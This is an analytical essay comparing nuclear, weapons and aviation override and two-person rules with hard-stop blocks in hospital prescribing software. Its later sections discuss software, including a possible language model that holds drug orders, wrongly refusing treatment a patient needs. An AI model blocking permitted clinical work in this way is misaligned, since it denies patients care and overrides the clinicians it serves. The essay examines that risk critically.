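On 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor lost the water supply that removed its heat. The reactor shut down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The valve's light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had power, not its position. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

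The emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. A gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, and the operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling it. Within a few minutes they turned off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The core overheated, and about half of it melted. The accident released only a little radiation outside the plant. The presidential commission that investigated concluded the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

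Three Mile Island is a strong argument against always letting operators overrule the safety system. The operators there were trained and attentive and had time to think, yet they overruled a safety system that was right. Asking them to confirm or explain their decision would probably not have helped, because they mistakenly believed the reactor's cooling system had too much water and would have given that as their reason.

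More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing a backup valve. This stopped the leak, but much too late to save the core. It helped that he hadn't spent the night working from the first crew's explanation. The second signer on an override needs the same independence.

After the accident, plants adopted procedures that state which readings must be normal before operators reduce the emergency cooling flow. Making it impossible to turn off the pumps would have been too crude, because emergency cooling can start by mistake and operators then have to stop it. The NRC says its staff used computer analyses to confirm that emergency procedures were technically sound. The rule that daily methotrexate requires a cancer diagnosis similarly allows an action only when a stated condition is met.

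Operators need no such conditions to shut a reactor down. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and both times operators shut down the reactor by hand. The NRC warns that a failure to shut down could rupture the reactor's cooling system. Nuclear plants can let everyone in the control room stop the reactor because an unnecessary shutdown is nearly always safer than a missed one, but a hospital can't assume that wrongly withholding a drug is safer than wrongly giving it.

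### Who may depart from a reactor's licence?

A reactor's licence sets detailed limits on how the company may run it. Paragraphs 50.54(x) and (y) of the nuclear regulations (eCFR) allow the company to depart from those limits in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect the public, and there must be no obvious permitted action that would protect them equally well. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve it beforehand. The company must then notify the NRC, normally within an hour.

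This does not always require two people, although it looks like a second-signature override. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed clarification, explains that the rule sets the lowest rank that can approve a departure. A senior operator who thinks of the action can also approve it. A more senior manager, even one without an operator's licence, can decide without a senior operator's agreement. An industry template had asked for both to agree, and the NRC left companies free to require this.

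A hospital could adopt the same conditions almost word for word. A clinician could bypass a block if the patient needed the treatment immediately, no permitted treatment would do as well, and a doctor or pharmacist of a stated rank agreed first. A nuclear plant must have a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running, but a small hospital can't always have someone equally senior available at night, so it might have to set a lower minimum rank.

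Newer regulations do vary the required approver's rank by plant. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* applies the same emergency rule to some newer reactors, and at certain plants it allows an operator with a general licence to give the approval. Hospitals could likewise let any doctor approve a first dose at night but require a specialist to approve the next one.

### Why nuclear weapons need two people

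The best-known nuclear two-person rule has a different purpose, which is to stop a single disturbed, disloyal or coerced person from using or damaging a weapon. The US military does not allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. In the launch centres for land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

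Each officer should also recognise an incorrect procedure, so the rule can catch some mistakes. But the officers check whether a launch order is authentic, and their job does not include deciding whether it is wise. If a president gave a valid order after a false warning of attack, both officers would be expected to turn their keys.

Hospitals have a similar safeguard against theft. When a nurse discards an unused opioid, a colleague usually has to watch and sign. That colleague only has to be present and honest, but someone approving a large dose of the same opioid also has to know the drug, look at the patient's record and be willing to disagree. Two honest doctors who share a wrong belief would satisfy the missile rule and still harm the patient.

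The Kegworth air disaster of 1989 is a closer parallel to how a second signature can fail. An engine failed on a British Midland 737. After discussing which one it was, the two pilots agreed on the wrong one and shut down the working engine. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing 47 people.

### Does the comparison hold?

The two industries differ from hospitals, and also from each other, in ways that affect how firmly a safety system should act.

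| Question | Airliner | Reactor | Drug order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a known safe state? | On the ground, yes; in the air, only continued controlled flight | Yes, shut down with cooling running | Often not, since the untreated patient may get worse |
| How good are the data? | Several sensors for most critical measurements | Up to four separate channels | Usually one record, with gaps and old entries |
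| How varied are the cases? | Few aircraft types, with tested limits | One plant that engineers have studied in detail | Every patient differs |
| What does a false stop cost? | From a few seconds to a crash | Mostly lost electricity | From nothing to the patient's life |
| Do operators train for failures? | Regularly, in simulators | Regularly, in simulators | Seldom for failures of the software |

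The most important difference is that clinical care lacks a safe state. A reactor can shut down on weak evidence because a shut-down reactor is usually safer, if the cooling works. Most false alarms cost the company electricity revenue, which gives it a reason to prevent them. When a hospital wrongly blocks a drug, the patient suffers the consequences, and the people who wrote the rule may never hear about it.

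Staff can postpone some treatments, such as a chemotherapy dose, for an hour while they check them, just as an airline can hold an aircraft on the ground. A patient in septic shock is more like an aircraft in flight, because doing nothing is also dangerous. The same drug can be used in both planned and urgent treatment, so a block may need different rules for each.

Rogers (2011), an anaesthetist who also teaches flying, makes this point in *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation*. Pilots don't fly if the equipment or the weather is not good enough, whereas doctors must sometimes operate on a dying patient. Patients also vary far more than aircraft do. Pilots seldom have to diagnose a fault, because the aircraft usually displays what is wrong and what to do. Doctors see emergencies often and develop judgement from them, while pilots train for events they may never meet. He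 would still borrow some aviation practices, including confidential near-miss reports and a structured way of making decisions.

These differences count most against blocks on diagnosis and choice of treatment, and less against a limit on an infusion pump, which works much like a limit on speed. The pilots of Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX also saw misleading displays, so Rogers's description of the cockpit is too favourable when sensors fail.

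Gaba (2011), a Stanford professor and private pilot who took the other side in the same debate, thinks borrowing from aviation has worked especially well in anaesthesia, intensive care, emergency medicine and surgery. Staff in these fields treat patients whose condition changes quickly, and they rely heavily on machines, so their mental work resembles a pilot's. But blocks can also do the most harm in these fields, because exceptions are most common there. The similarity is therefore a better reason to copy how pilots train and work together than to copy aviation's hard limits.

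Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, argue that healthcare is more like 20 industries than one, and that ideas from other industries work only when carefully adapted. Hospitals have often copied tools without the organisation that supports them. For example, they collect millions of incident reports, but many lack the trained investigators who make such reports useful in other industries. A hospital that installs hard stops without anyone to review refused orders would repeat this mistake.

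Two examples from aviation could help in designing overrides. Airlines use a "minimum equipment list", which can exceed 400 pages, to decide whether an aircraft may fly with something broken. The list might allow the flight, for instance, only if two other systems work and the crew avoids a certain manoeuvre. A hospital could write similar exceptions to its blocks before anyone needs them. The penicillin block, for example, could include an exception for syphilis in pregnancy. Airlines also have a maintenance rule for certain twin-engine aircraft and routes, under which the same engineer may not do the same job on both engines, in case they make the same mistake twice. This rule protects the independence of the two engines, but a routine co-signature does not do the same for two doctors' judgements.

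Other researchers are more optimistic about borrowing from aviation. Lewis, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2011), in *Counterheroism, Common Knowledge, and Ergonomics*, describe 15 ways aviation counters errors and suggest that healthcare could use more of them. They also propose estimating the costs and benefits of each. For a hard stop, that estimate would have to include treatment that patients missed because of it.

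### Training for the day the software is wrong

Pilots practise for failures as part of their job. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), a group of clinicians and airline safety staff, report in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that the European Union requires pilots to complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years. They propose exercises in which an AI system fails and clinicians have to decide whether to trust it. They also suggest unannounced periods without AI.

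One concern in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* is that people lose skills that software exercises for them. The paper cites a study in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopy became worse at finding growths without it, and their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points. It notes that American regulators want pilots to keep up their manual flying for this reason, and argues that surgeons should keep up their manual skills too. A dose block could have a similar effect if doctors stopped checking their own arithmetic. The risk would be greatest when they moved to a hospital without the block, or when the software failed.

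Pilots also follow a rule that when they lose track of what the automation is doing, they reduce its level step by step, or turn it off, until they understand the situation again. Ong and colleagues compare this with automated anaesthesia, where the doctor can take over if the patient's readings leave the expected range. A doctor facing an absolute hard stop has no lower level of automation to choose. The nearest equivalent is a pharmacist who can enter the order another way.

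The comparison is weaker still for language models. Pilots may use automatic landing systems only within certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind. A language model has no such limits, and its wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. A hospital could set its own limits, for instance by letting a model hold orders only for the drugs and patient groups in which it had passed a test. For other orders, the model could still warn the clinician.

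Before a hospital turns on any block, it could run a drill at three in the morning. In a simulated emergency, a doctor would order a drug the patient needed, and the software would wrongly refuse it because the patient's recorded weight was incorrect. Observers would time how long the doctor took to understand the refusal, reach someone who could lift it and get the drug to the patient. If that took 20 minutes and the patient could wait only five, the hospital would have found the problem before it affected a real patient.
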